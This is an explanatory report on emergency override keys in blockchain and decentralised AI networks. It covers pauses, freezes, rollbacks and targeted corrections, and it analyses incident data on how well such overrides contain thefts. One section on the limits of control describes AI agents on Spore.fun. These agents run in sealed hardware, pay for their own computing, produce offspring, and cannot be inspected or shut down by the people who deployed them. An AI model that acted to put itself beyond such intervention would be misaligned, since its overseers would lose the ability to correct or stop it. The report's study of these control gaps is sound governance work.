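# Emergency override keys in decentralised AI networks: safety valve, backdoor and the right to fork

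## What is an emergency override key, and what can it undo?

A decentralised AI network is a system in which many independent parties train, run or pay for artificial intelligence under shared rules, which they usually record on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold identical copies of and extend by agreement, one batch of entries (a block) at a time. Because no single company operates such a network, nobody has the ordinary authority to stop it when something goes wrong. Some networks therefore give a few people an emergency override key, which is a cryptographic key or set of keys that lets them change the network's records or rules outside the normal procedure. The holders can use it to halt the network during an attack, block a thief's account or return stolen money, but a thief who obtains the key can take over the network. Most experience with such keys comes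 from blockchains that handle money and run no AI, and most of the rest comes from one large AI network, Bittensor.

Tarn is a hypothetical network in which five organisations each run one computer that checks proposed changes to the network's records, or ledger. These computers and their operators are called validators, and a change takes effect when four of the five agree. The validators agree on the network's state, which is everything Tarn currently records as true. The state includes the balance of every account in credits, Tarn's own currency, as well as the list of accounts that may publish a new version of the shared AI model, the rewards due to the people who train it, and which version is official. The model is a very large file of learned numbers, called weights, stored on the participants' own disks. The ledger holds only a short fingerprint of the official file, so that anyone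 with a copy can check that it is the right one. Customers pay credits to AI agents, which are programs with their own accounts that use the shared model to do jobs such as writing a report or booking freight.

Ordinary changes need the account owner's signature. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method. Each user has a secret private key and a public key that everyone can see. The user's software reduces a transaction to a short digest and encrypts the digest with the private key. A validator decrypts it with the public key, recomputes the digest from the transaction it received, and compares the two. If anyone has altered the transaction on the way, the digests differ and the validator discards the transaction.

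Tarn's override key uses the same mathematics, but it has three parts. The founder, a security company and a university laboratory each hold one, and any two of them must sign an instruction before it takes effect. This arrangement is called a 2-of-3 multisig. Tarn's software gives an instruction with two valid signatures root access, which is permission to execute any privileged operation on the network, including replacing its rules.

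Substrate, a toolkit for building blockchains, includes a ready-made override module called sudo, short for "superuser do". According to the module's documentation, Polkadot's *Crate pallet_sudo*, developers name the key in the network's initial configuration, only one such key can exist at a time, and only its current holder can appoint a successor. The key's most far-reaching use is to replace the program that defines the network's rules. According to Polkadot's *Runtime Upgrades*, this takes one special transaction, which either a vote or the sudo key can authorise, depending on how the developers configured the chain. Where sudo replaces voting, as in Substrate's tutorial *Upgrade a running network*, the key holder alone can make the change.

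People who dislike a change can fork the network, continuing a copy of it from the shared history under different rules or different people. Liu and colleagues distinguish a soft fork, whose new rules remain compatible with the old software, from a hard fork, which is incompatible and can permanently split the network in two. Ethereum, a large blockchain, split this way in 2016, when most of its community adopted a hard fork to reverse a theft of more than $60 million from an investment fund called The DAO. A minority kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

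### From alarm to restart

Suppose that Tarn adds a block every ten minutes and that nothing goes wrong up to block 80. In block 81, an attacker exploits a fault in the payment code to create 50,000 counterfeit credits. The attacker also uses a stolen publishing permission to register a tampered file, version 8, as the official model in place of version 7. By block 99, about three hours later, the attacker has spent 10,000 of the credits, forty agents have loaded version 8, and several hundred people have done ordinary business. The keyholders can pause the network, freeze accounts, roll the state back or correct particular records. Each response follows the same steps (alarm, evidence, signatures, instruction, application, restart), but what those steps require differs greatly from one response to another.

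A **pause** stops activity without changing any records. The alarm may come from a monitoring program or from a user who notices odd balances, and it may come late. In its post-mortem of a December 2025 attack on its own blockchain, Flow (2026) reports that the first warning came almost two hours after counterfeiting began. The standard check on the total supply of tokens missed the attack because the attacker had copied existing tokens without using the code that mints new ones. Tarn's keyholders can order a pause on little evidence, since they need to know only that something is badly wrong and can work out later who did it. One of them drafts an instruction to reject all ordinary transactions. A second checks that the draft does what it should, and both sign. The instruction then enters the network as a transaction. Each validator's software compares the signatures with the override key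 in the state, finds that they match and executes the order. The pause takes effect once four validators have reached the same result.

How the network restarts depends on whether block production has stopped. If the validators still produce blocks and only reject ordinary transactions, the keyholders can lift the pause with a second signed instruction. If block production has stopped, no instruction can enter the ledger, and the validators must restart their machines by hand with repaired software. A pause preserves every balance and the whole history, but it delays all valid transactions, which Liu and colleagues list among the drawbacks of what they call a network freezer. Tarn's honest agents go unpaid and miss deadlines. A pause also does not stop a program that is already running on somebody's computer, so an agent with version 8 in memory can go on writing to customers during the pause.

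A **freeze** blocks chosen accounts while the rest of the network continues. It starts with the same alarm, but the evidence must identify specific accounts, because the signed instruction lists the only accounts whose transactions validators will refuse. Flow's investigators began with about 1,500 addresses and cut the list to 1,060, less than 0.01 per cent of all accounts. The attacker controlled a small share of these, and most belonged to people who had unknowingly swapped genuine tokens for counterfeit ones on an exchange. These people could see their holdings but not move them, in many cases until less than a day after the network reopened.

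A freeze therefore leaves people's records intact but stops them from using those records. It also has to cover every route by which money can leave. When Sonic, another blockchain, froze an attacker's addresses in November 2025, most of the funds still escaped. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) attributes this to signed approvals, which the attacker used to let an unfrozen address withdraw the money. Restarting after a freeze means clearing accounts one by one, and somebody has to decide what proof of innocence is enough.

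A **rollback** returns the entire state to an earlier point and discards everything after it. The keyholders need to identify only the last clean block, which in Tarn is block 80, and do not have to trace any counterfeit credits. They sign an order outside the ledger, and the validators stop, load a saved copy of the state at block 80 and restart from there. A privileged transaction in block 100 could not do this because it is added to the end of the history, so it can overwrite today's balances but cannot remove blocks 81 to 99 from the ledger. Liu and colleagues use the same block numbers to describe a hard fork that rolls back a chain, in which blocks 81 to 99 disappear and the next block is a new block 81.

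The rollback restores version 7 as the official model and erases all the counterfeit credits, along with every honest transaction from those three hours. An agent that delivered a report in block 90 loses its fee, while the customer keeps the report and gets the credits back. The problems are worse when someone outside Tarn keeps separate records. If a user sold credits for dollars on an exchange in block 95, the rollback returns the credits to the seller, who still has the dollars, and the exchange bears the loss. Flow and its partners considered returning to a checkpoint from before the attack but decided against it because exchanges and the bridges that carry tokens between blockchains held independent records that would no longer have matched.

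A **targeted correction** changes chosen records and keeps the rest of the history. It needs the most evidence of the four, because the keyholders must know which records are false and what the true values are. In Tarn, the keyholders can use two signatures to destroy the 40,000 counterfeit credits still in the attacker's account, cancel the stolen publishing permission and name version 7 as the official model. The other 10,000 credits are harder to correct because they now belong to merchants who gave goods in exchange for them. The keyholders must either take those credits from the merchants or accept the inflation.

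Flow's correction took about a month. The validators installed an upgrade that gave the Community Governance Council a limited power to seize and destroy counterfeit tokens. The council used proceeds recovered from the attacker and funds from the Flow Foundation's treasury to repair the trading pools that had taken in counterfeits. In a closing update on 30 January 2026, Flow (2026) reported that 87.4 billion counterfeit tokens had been destroyed. The correction left the legitimate transaction history intact and was itself publicly recorded. About $3.9 million had already left for other blockchains, where neither the council nor the validators had any power over it. Even a successful correction damages the assurance that only an owner's signature can move a balance.

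### Why the key depends on the validators

An override key works only while enough validators run software that recognises it. In Substrate's module, as Polkadot describes it, the software checks whether the account that issues a privileged call matches the key in storage, and returns an error if it does not. That check is a few lines of code on the validators' machines. If four of Tarn's five validators install a version without those lines, valid signatures from all three keyholders will have no effect. Two validators are too few to disable the key this way, but they can stall the override by switching off their machines. The remaining three cannot supply the four votes that a new block needs, so all other transactions stall too.

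Validators still obey the key by default. On chains that store the network's rules in the state, such as Substrate-based ones, a privileged upgrade takes effect without any action by the operators. An operator who wants to refuse it has to notice in time, obtain different software and persuade others to run it too. Validators can therefore resist the key, but only by coordinating, and an emergency leaves little time for that.

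Validators who coordinate can carry out an override without a key. In Flow's halt, independent operators in several parts of the world agreed to stop accepting transactions just under six hours after the first malicious one. The validators of BNB Chain, the blockchain associated with the exchange Binance, stopped producing blocks in October 2022 during an attack on one of its bridges. Validators can also freeze accounts. After thieves took $220 million in May 2025 from Cetus, a trading application on the Sui blockchain, Sui's validators froze $162 million of it by declining to process transactions from two addresses. Liu and colleagues add a blunter method that bypasses validators, in which regulators order internet providers to block a blockchain's traffic.

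The absence of an override key therefore guarantees a network's users less than it seems to. Without a key, there is no quick and certain way to intervene, but the validators can still do whatever they agree on among themselves, which could be a great deal when there are only five of them, as in Tarn.

### Who may act, and how widely

Pauses, freezes and votes can be combined in so many ways that people arguing about "the backdoor" mean quite different things. Elem and Talmon classify these combinations by scope, meaning how much an action affects, and authority, meaning who can trigger it. They distinguish five levels of scope, from the broadest to the most precise.

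| Scope | What the action touches | In Tarn | A case on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Every application and account | Reject all transactions | BNB Chain's halt, October 2022 |
| Asset | One currency or token, whoever holds it | Block transfers of credits | A halt on outflows of major tokens from Gnosis Chain's bridge, November 2025 |
| Protocol | One whole application | Close the market where customers hire agents | Cork Protocol's pause of its remaining markets, May 2025 |
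| Module | One function of an application | Stop payouts to agents but keep taking jobs | MakerDAO's pause of a facility for exchanging one stablecoin, March 2023 |
| Account | Named accounts only | Block the attacker | Flow's restriction of 1,060 accounts, December 2025 |

A precise override spares bystanders, but the keyholders need evidence to use it, and the developers must have built the right switch beforehand. If Tarn's software has only one switch for the whole market, its keyholders cannot stop payouts without stopping the whole market.

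Authority takes three forms. One is a signer set, a fixed group of keyholders who can act on their signatures alone. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, have this kind of power over their own tokens. In January 2026, one such company, Tether, froze $182 million in wallets that it linked to Venezuela's state oil company. Users had no vote, and Tether could act as soon as its staff decided.

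A delegated body is a council or committee with bounded emergency powers, usually with a mandate, a duty to report and some accountability afterwards. One example is the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions on behalf of Ethereum. In April 2026 thieves took about $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO, and part of it ended up on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes the council's response. Contributors prepared a set of instructions, and the council's members checked and signed them; a comment beneath the announcement gives the threshold as nine of twelve. In one indivisible operation, the instructions replaced a contract on Ethereum with a version that could send a transaction in another account's name, used it to move 30,766 ether (the Ethereum currency) from the thieves' address to a locked one, and restored the original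 contract. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the money. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported the action within about an hour, at 12.26 a.m. Eastern Time on 21 April, so it must have taken place late on 20 April, although the announcement dates it a day later.

Arbitrum calls this a freeze, but it was in effect also a targeted correction, because the council moved a balance without its owner's signature. Robby Greenfield, who commented on the announcement, supported the outcome but objected that the power to impersonate any address was not limited to recovering stolen funds. A body with a narrow mandate may still hold a general technical power, and the same objection would apply to Tarn's two signatures.

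The third form, a governance process, requires a formal vote or broad coordination across the community. In Sui's case, Cetus asked for a vote on an upgrade that would recover the frozen $162 million. The Sui Foundation abstained, and 90.9 per cent of the voting stake was in favour. The recovered funds went to a 4-of-6 multisig for distribution to the victims. Elem and Talmon treat the case as a hybrid because there was time for a vote only after the validators had frozen the money.

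These forms are not sharply separated. A signer set and a council may both operate through a multisig, in which case an outsider cannot tell them apart from the code. They differ in their mandate, which has to be judged from documents and conduct. Elem and Talmon classify BNB Chain's halt, which validators coordinated, under signer sets, but the freeze by Sui's validators under delegated bodies. When the exchange Bybit listed VeChain among blockchains with hidden freezing powers, VeChain objected that its validators enforce a blocklist the community approved by vote in December 2019, and that no administrator's key is involved. The effect on the owner of a blocked account is the same either way, but it matters a good deal to everyone else whether three people or several thousand must agree before another account is blocked.

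The classification also leaves out what the action does to its target. Its category for targeted interventions by delegated bodies covers both the restriction of Flow's accounts, which temporarily blocked the use of property, and an operation at StakeWise, a staking service, which reassigned property. At StakeWise, an emergency committee destroyed tokens in a thief's wallet and created replacements under the project's control. To know what an override key permits, one needs to know how widely it acts, who can authorise its use, and whether it pauses, freezes, rolls back or corrects.

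### Six layers, and what an override reaches in each

On a blockchain that only keeps accounts, the ledger's state is nearly everything that matters, but an AI network has much more outside its ledger. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) divides decentralised AI into six layers: model weights, training, compute, harness, identity and ownership. Each can range from central control to none. The paper argues that when several layers are moderately decentralised, the effects accumulate until no one can govern the whole system by intervening at a single point.

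Hu and Rong trace the resulting trouble to two gaps. An accountability gap exists where nobody can find a person or organisation to hold responsible for the system. An incapacitation gap exists where that party is known, and even willing, but cannot alter or stop the running system. They illustrate the incapacitation gap with Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that hides the origin of payments. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the program went on processing transactions. Hu and Rong conclude that punishment had no effect on the code. Their own sources also support a weaker conclusion, that the program survived but sanctions sharply reduced its use by way of the companies that connect users to it.

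An override key directly addresses the incapacitation gap, because anyone who can produce the specified signatures can alter the system. It addresses the accountability gap only if people know who holds the key. How far it addresses either gap depends on the layer of the network it applies to.

**Model weights.** Tarn's keyholders can name version 7 as official again, and every agent that follows the official record will load it. They cannot delete version 8 from the disks of those who downloaded it. Hu and Rong quote a review by Casper and colleagues, which says openly released models can "spread irreversibly". The keyholders also cannot recall a good model that they would rather have kept private.

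**Training.** In a network that trains a model jointly, the state usually determines whose contributions count and who receives rewards. An override can stop the rewards, exclude a saboteur's contributions or make an earlier checkpoint the starting point for further work. It cannot stop participants from continuing elsewhere with the checkpoint they already have. Hu and Rong borrow the name "No-Off Problem" for the inability of any one party to halt a collectively trained model. The company Prime Intellect has already used joint training to produce a model with 32 billion parameters, on a worldwide swarm of computers that anyone could join.

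**Compute.** Keyholders can remove a machine from the network's register and stop paying for its work, which may be enough to make an operator who runs it for money quit. But they cannot switch the machine off. A desktop computer can run a reduced version of a fairly capable model without connecting to the network, and open markets such as Akash and io.net rent processors to anyone who pays.

Hu and Rong use **harness** to mean everything that turns a model into an agent: its standing instructions, its memory, its guardrails and the tools it may use. An override can withdraw a permission that the ledger enforces, so Tarn's keyholders could forbid an agent to spend more than ten credits a day. It cannot change instructions in a file on the operator's computer. Anyone can copy an open-source harness, alter it and deploy it within hours.

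**Identity.** An override can cancel an agent's registration and the reputation attached to it. If registration is anonymous, the operator can open a new account. A network that verifies its operators' identities can keep excluded operators out, but many of its founders will have wanted to avoid identity checks.

The **ownership** layer concerns who has the final say over an agent. The override key belongs to this layer, as one of the shared arrangements that Hu and Rong place between control by a single owner and control by nobody. Keyholders can freeze an agent's credits on Tarn, but they have no power over its dollars in a bank or its tokens on another blockchain.

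The agents on Spore.fun, a platform that Hu and Rong have studied since 2025, are at the far end of this last scale. They hold their own money, pay for their own computing and have produced five generations of offspring. They run inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. The people who deployed them cannot inspect them, seize their funds or shut them down. *Sovereign Agents*, an earlier paper on such agents by Hu and Rong (2026), uses "override power" for the capacity to intervene decisively when something must stop, and "infrastructural hardness" for a system's resistance to intervention. In its account, an agent's hardness comes entirely from the infrastructure it runs on.

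The protection an agent inherits from its network can be weaker than they allow. They write that a validator cannot selectively censor particular programs without breaking the protocol's rules. But Sui's validators blocked two addresses in 2025, and the network's stakeholders then endorsed the outcome. Tarn's keyholders could block an agent in sealed hardware in the same way. They could not extract its private key, but they could instruct the validators to ignore whatever that key signs. The agent would lose the use of its account but keep running for as long as it had money somewhere else.

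### Acts with no undo

By block 99, Tarn's forty agents have used the tampered model to email reports to customers, book freight and post articles on the web. No balance or fingerprint in the state corresponds to these acts, so no override can undo them. The evidence on this point comes from engineering work on AI agents in general, most of it on agents controlled by a single operator. A decentralised network has the same difficulties and less coordination.

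*Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on how agents can change course mid-task, distinguishes an agent's epistemic state (its context, beliefs and accumulated information) from the world state (whatever its actions have changed outside it). A cooperating operator can roll back a Tarn agent's epistemic state by clearing its memory and reloading version 7. Whether the world state can also be rolled back depends on each action the agent took.

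The usual remedy is compensation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) formally requires that every operation *o* an agent has carried out on an external system since the last checkpoint have an inverse operation *o*⁻¹ that restores the external state. The idea comes from databases, where engineers break a long transaction into short ones and pair each with a second transaction that cancels it. A freight booking can be cancelled, perhaps for a fee, but an email has no inverse. The paper proposes sorting actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable ones, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. Even compensable actions become difficult to reverse when several agents have worked at once, because cancelling one agent's booking may disrupt what another has built on it. Tarn's forty agents answer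 to many different operators, and the keyholders cannot order any of them to cancel anything.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. It also warns that an agent restarted after a rollback may repeat an action it has already performed, or regain a permission it has already used up. Suppose a customer authorises one bank payment in block 78, and the agent makes it in block 90, where Tarn records the permission as used. A rollback to block 80 makes the permission valid again but does not reverse the bank payment. The agent then finds an unused permission in the ledger and pays a second time. A targeted correction avoids this error because it leaves the entry in block 90 in place.

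The remaining option is to control actions before they happen. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that every tool available to an agent be labelled with what its user could later restore or compensate for, on a five-class scale from R0 to R4. The default setting requires approval before any action in the upper three classes. On Tarn, this check would have to run in each agent's harness on the operator's own machine, so the operator could remove it.

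## How much harm do emergency overrides prevent?

The argument for an override key starts with speed. A thief who finds a fault in a network's code can empty it in minutes, sometimes in a single transaction, while a vote of the network's users takes days or weeks. A vote is also public, so a thief who can still reach the money gets plenty of warning. Most attacks are small and a few enormous ones cause most of the losses, so a key that sits unused for years could justify itself by stopping one of them. Many blockchain developers have already accepted some version of this reasoning. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 networks by the exchange Bybit, which found that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add that ability with fairly minor changes.

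The evidence on how well overrides work comes from blockchains without AI, so it covers stolen funds but not harms such as a tampered model.

### What 705 incidents show

Elem and Talmon collected 705 attacks and failures from 2016 to 2026. They excluded ten economic collapses, such as those of the Terra currency and the exchange FTX, because no pause could have prevented the $61.8 billion in losses. They also excluded 94 cases, with losses of $7.4 billion, in which nobody could technically have intervened, including phishing and frauds by a project's own founders. An override could have applied to the remaining 601 incidents, which caused losses of $9.6 billion.

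Somebody used an override in only 130 of the 601 incidents (22 per cent), but those incidents account for $7.5 billion, or 78 per cent, of the losses. Official post-mortems and forum discussions documented 52 interventions well enough for the researchers to check the timing, the outcome and who had acted. The researchers sorted these by whether a fixed set of signers, a council or a vote had authorised them.

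| Who acted | Cases | Median time to containment | Average success | Money protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| Vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

Elem and Talmon conclude that councils are usually the best choice, since they act almost as fast as signers and cause less distrust. They also found that fewer than 50 of the 601 incidents caused about 80 per cent of the losses, which supports the claim that a key is justified by its value in rare catastrophes.

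### How far to trust the success rates

The 38 per cent success rate is the average of the percentages Elem and Talmon give each case, not the proportion of interventions that worked. Each percentage appears to be the share of the money that the intervention saved, since the 73 per cent for Sui roughly matches the $162 million that validators froze out of $220 million stolen.

The 87.8 per cent for votes is the average of only five scores. Ethereum's 2016 fork, Gnosis Chain's December 2025 fork and MakerDAO's March 2023 pause each score 100, Sui scores 73 and VeChain's blocklist scores 66. On Gnosis Chain and Sui, somebody had already frozen the stolen money before the community decided what to do with it. MakerDAO was responding to a stablecoin that had lost its dollar peg, not to a theft. The average therefore mostly describes recovery without time pressure, as Elem and Talmon acknowledge.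 It is not evidence that a vote could stop an attack in progress, and the Gnosis fork took about 30 days.

The gap between signers and councils is less misleading but still weak evidence. There are only nine council cases, so changing one from total failure to total success would raise the council average by 11 points, and the whole gap is 16 points. The two groups may also face different attacks. Signers can act first, so they may get the fast, confused emergencies in which most of the money is gone before anyone can respond, while councils get those that leave time for a meeting. If so, giving the signers' cases to a council would not raise the success rate to 54 per cent and might lower it.

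Averages also make the typical override look more effective than it is. Among interventions that covered a whole network or application, the median score was 10 per cent, so half of them saved a tenth of the money or less. The median for interventions limited to particular accounts or functions was 25.8 per cent. In *Legitimate Overrides*, a forum post about the project, Elem (2026) counts 137 interventions instead of 130 and reports that only 26.5 per cent of the capital at risk was recovered. A simple average gives a small theft the same weight as a huge one, which may be why that figure is so much lower than most of the rates in the table.

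Elem and Talmon measure response times from the first credible alert, which can come long after an attack begins. When thieves took $625 million from the Ronin bridge in 2022, six days passed before anyone noticed. In October 2024 an attacker who had compromised developers' wallets began draining Radiant Capital, a lending service, at 15.46 UTC. Radiant's council had paused the service on all the affected chains by 17.40, but the attacker took about $50 million. Elem and Talmon also recommend the fastest possible override against flash-loan attacks, in which the thief borrows a huge sum, uses it and repays it within one transaction. Even a 30-minute response is too slow to interrupt a single transaction, so it can only stop the thief from repeating the attack or moving the money away.

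Estimating how much an override saved requires knowing what would have happened without it. The closest case to a controlled comparison is the November 2025 attack on the Balancer exchange, because the same attack hit two versions of its trading pools. On the older version, the team's power to pause had expired and the attack succeeded. On the newer version the power was still active, so when a monitoring company called Hypernative detected the attack, the team paused the pools and contained the loss. This is only one attack, but it is stronger evidence than the averages that a pause can work. Money can sometimes be recovered without an override. Euler Finance, a lending service with no quick override, lost $197 million in March 2023 but negotiated with the attacker, who returned much of it.

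Elem and Talmon cite a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to support their claim that losses follow a power law, but their result would normally count against it. A power law is a distribution in which a few events are vastly larger than the rest, and they report an exponent α of about 1.33. The test measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the fitted one, which here is 0.150, or 15 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.001. In a goodness-of-fit test, the hypothesis being tested is that the data follow the fitted curve, so a p-value this small means that data from a true power law would almost never fit so badly.

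The claim that a few attacks cause most of the losses still holds, because it comes from adding up the incidents and doesn't depend on a fitted curve. But any precise forecast of how large the next catastrophe could be is unreliable. In the slides for their paper, Elem and Talmon infer from the curve's exponent, 1.33, that losses have a finite average but an infinite variance. That is true if 1.33 is the exponent for the probability of exceeding a given loss. If it is the exponent for the density of losses, the other common convention, the average is infinite as well.

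### Containment and recovery on Sui, Flow and Sonic

In May 2025, Sui's validators froze the $162 million using a configurable list of blocked addresses that their software could read. They could not freeze the other $58 million. Later, 90.9 per cent of the voting stake approved an upgrade that moved the frozen money without the thieves' signatures. Cetus (the trading application that had lost the money), the Sui Foundation and the security company OtterSec shared the keys to the account that received it.

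Sui needed both the freeze, which stopped the thieves from emptying the two addresses during the days a vote takes, and the vote, which allowed the victims to get money back. Elem and Talmon nevertheless credit the whole 73 per cent to the vote in their averages.

Flow's validators were slower, halting the network in December 2025 about four hours after the first warning, by which time about $3.9 million had left the network. The halt prevented further losses, but their size is hard to estimate. The attacker had created billions of counterfeit tokens, and valuing them at the market price would give far too high a total, because selling that many would have collapsed the price. A fair estimate would depend on how much the attacker could have sold before exchanges stopped accepting the tokens, which nobody knows.

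Flow's choice of remedy also prevented harm that the override itself could have done. A rollback would have erased about six hours of everybody's transactions. Flow kept them by making a targeted correction, which it called isolated recovery. This was possible only because investigators could trace the counterfeits from account to account. When investigators cannot trace counterfeits, keyholders may have to choose between a rollback and leaving the false records in place.

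Sonic acted faster than Flow but saved much less. The Balancer attack had spread to Beets, an exchange on Sonic's blockchain, and within two hours Sonic Labs froze the suspected addresses with a function named freezeAccount. The function blocked only transfers that the frozen accounts sent themselves. It did not stop an unfrozen address from submitting permits, which are approvals the attacker had signed, and 78.5 per cent of the money escaped.

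StakeWise, also hit by the attack, recovered $20.7 million by destroying and reissuing the stolen tokens, so the attacker could not use a permit to withdraw them. The comparison suggests that an override's speed matters less than whether it blocks every way of moving the funds, which is difficult to establish without a rehearsal. It also gives keyholders a reason to want broader powers, because seizing stolen funds is more reliable than blocking their transfer.

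### Overrides in 2026

Arbitrum's Security Council used its emergency powers at least four times in 2026. Its freeze in April shows how slow a council can be. The theft from Kelp DAO took place on 18 April, according to BitPinas' *Arbitrum Freezes $70M from KelpDAO Exploit, Intercepting North Korean Hackers* (2026), and the council froze the stolen ETH more than two days later, late on 20 April. Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* quotes council member Griff Green on the "countless hours of technical, practical, ethical, and political debate" before the decision. Nine of the twelve members voted in favour.

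The council secured about $71 million, roughly a quarter of what the thieves had taken. It could still do this after a long delay because the thieves had not moved that money. One commenter on Arbitrum's announcement asked the council to publish a full timeline, since a delay of days rather than hours would be a reason to reconsider its signing threshold or monitoring. Others asked for written criteria for when the council may bypass a vote.

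Two of the council's actions were preventive. In May the Arbitrum Foundation told the council about a fault in a governance contract that could have removed the network bridge's permission to submit proposals. According to Arbitrum, the council repaired the fault about 66 hours later and no funds were ever at risk. *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동* (채, 2026) reported that on 2 October the council blocked new programs written for Stylus, one of the systems for running applications on Arbitrum, because of fears of AI-driven attacks. Existing programs kept running. Such actions may be worth more than any rescue, but a table of losses cannot show their benefit, because nobody can tell how many attacks they prevented.

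A much larger test came on 29 October, when attackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) attributes the theft to a North Korean group. The attackers tricked Binance's own systems into signing the withdrawals, and most of the money left within about twenty minutes. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) describes a single transaction at 20.24 UTC that moved $2.53 billion. No override acted quickly enough to prevent it.

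Overrides stopped the attackers from keeping everything they stole. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), the stablecoin company Tether froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main sweep, and its competitor Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Donnelly puts the total eventually frozen at $2.84 billion, about 44 per cent of the stolen funds, and the amount in assets that nobody can freeze at $3.33 billion. Bitcoin and ether, for example, have no issuer with a key to freeze them. The freezes also hurt innocent people, since some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers, according to Daodu's *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (2026).

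Arbitrum's council accounted for about one per cent of the frozen total. It moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own ARB tokens, worth $30 million together according to Brooks's *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026). This time the council needed less than four hours, judging by the freeze time in 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). It impersonated the attackers' address, as it had in April, and so avoided Sonic's problem. The council's transactions moved the assets and used up the address's next serial numbers, which invalidated any transactions the attackers had already signed with those numbers (Basis Desk, *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds*, 2026).

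The owner still had to wait for the money after the freeze. Binance asked for it on 5 November, and CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the vote reached its quorum on 2 December, with 160.6 million ARB in favour against a threshold of 150 million. Voting was due to close on 4 December, and a delay of at least 18 days follows, so Binance cannot receive the money until more than seven weeks after the freeze. An injunction from a court in Abu Dhabi could delay the payment further. As on Sui, a small group froze the money and a vote decides where it goes. A figure that counts frozen money as recovered on the day of the freeze therefore includes money that the victims may not receive for months, if at all.

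### Weighing the benefit against the standing cost

An override can prevent a great deal of harm and still be a bad bargain if its existence drives users away. Elem and Talmon put both sides into one formula for the expected cost of an arrangement *m*:

Expected cost(*m*) = standing cost(*m*) + Σ Pr(*h*) × [time(*m*) × damage rate(*h*) + disruption(*m*)]

The standing cost is the trust and value a network loses because the key exists, even if nobody uses it. Σ sums over every type of attack *h*. Pr(*h*) is the chance of that attack in the period under study, time(*m*) is how long the arrangement takes to contain it, and the damage rate is the loss per minute until then. Disruption is the harm the override does to bystanders, which the formula treats as a single shock however long a pause lasts.

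Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical AI network, has grown to be worth $2 billion. Each year it faces a 5 per cent chance of an attack that drains $200,000 a minute until $400 million has gone, which takes about 33 hours. Any intervention causes $5 million of disruption. As a guess, the standing cost of the key is $40 million a year if a few signers hold it, $10 million if a council holds it and $2 million if only a vote can trigger it. A council that needs 75 minutes to act limits the theft to $15 million. With disruption, the loss from an attack is $20 million, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. Adding the council's standing cost brings the total to $11 million a year.

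| Who can act | Standing cost | Theft, if attacked | Disruption, if attacked | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers, in 30 minutes | $40m | $6m | $5m | $40.6m |
| Council, in 75 minutes | $10m | $15m | $5m | $11.0m |
| Vote, after several days | $2m | $400m | $5m | $22.3m |
| Nobody (no key) | $0 | $400m | $0 | $20.0m |

These results cap the loss, calculated as the damage rate multiplied by the time to containment, at the most that the attacker could take. The published formula has no such cap, and it doesn't make sense without one. A seven-day vote would allow a theft of just over $2 billion, more than the whole network is worth, and its expected cost would be $103 million a year. With no key at all, the time to containment and the cost would both be infinite, so any key, however unpopular, would be better than none.

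In this example the vote is worse than having no key, because it comes after the theft is over and the formula doesn't count recovered money. If the vote could recover more than $45 million of the $400 million, it would be better than having no key. Recovering that much would probably require an earlier freeze, as on Sui.

The formula also assumes that every intervention works. If each arrangement instead saved the average share that Elem and Talmon found, an attack would still cause $182 million in losses under the council, which would cost $19.4 million a year, barely less than having no key. Signers would cost about $53 million. The vote would appear to cost the least, at $4.7 million, but only because its average share saved, 87.8 per cent, comes from cases in which speed hardly mattered.

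The guesses about standing cost matter even more. The council is cheaper than having no key only if its standing cost is below $19 million, a little under one per cent of the network's value. If users minded signers no more than a council, and both had a standing cost of $10 million, the signers would be cheaper by only $450,000 a year, the estimated value of their 45-minute advantage. Having no key would also be cheaper than having a council if the chance of attack fell below about 2.6 per cent a year.

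Elem and Talmon suggest calculating the standing cost by multiplying the network's market value by a discount rate and by (1 − *s*), where *s* is the community's average sentiment on a scale from −1 to +1. To measure sentiment, they ran 271 posts through a program that scores the emotional tone of words. The overall average was +0.028, almost exactly neutral. Group averages ranged from −0.267 for general Twitter discussions of hacks to +0.236 for discussions of recoveries, so sentiment would raise or lower the standing cost by about a quarter at most.

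The discount rate has a far larger effect, and they did not measure it. The guesses for Tarn imply rates of 2 per cent for signers, 0.5 per cent for a council and 0.1 per cent for a vote, and the data on the 705 incidents cannot confirm or refute them. In his forum post, Elem asks readers what rate each mechanism should have. The paper therefore describes the standing cost and the disruption as "structured thinking tools" rather than quantities that a designer can estimate with confidence.

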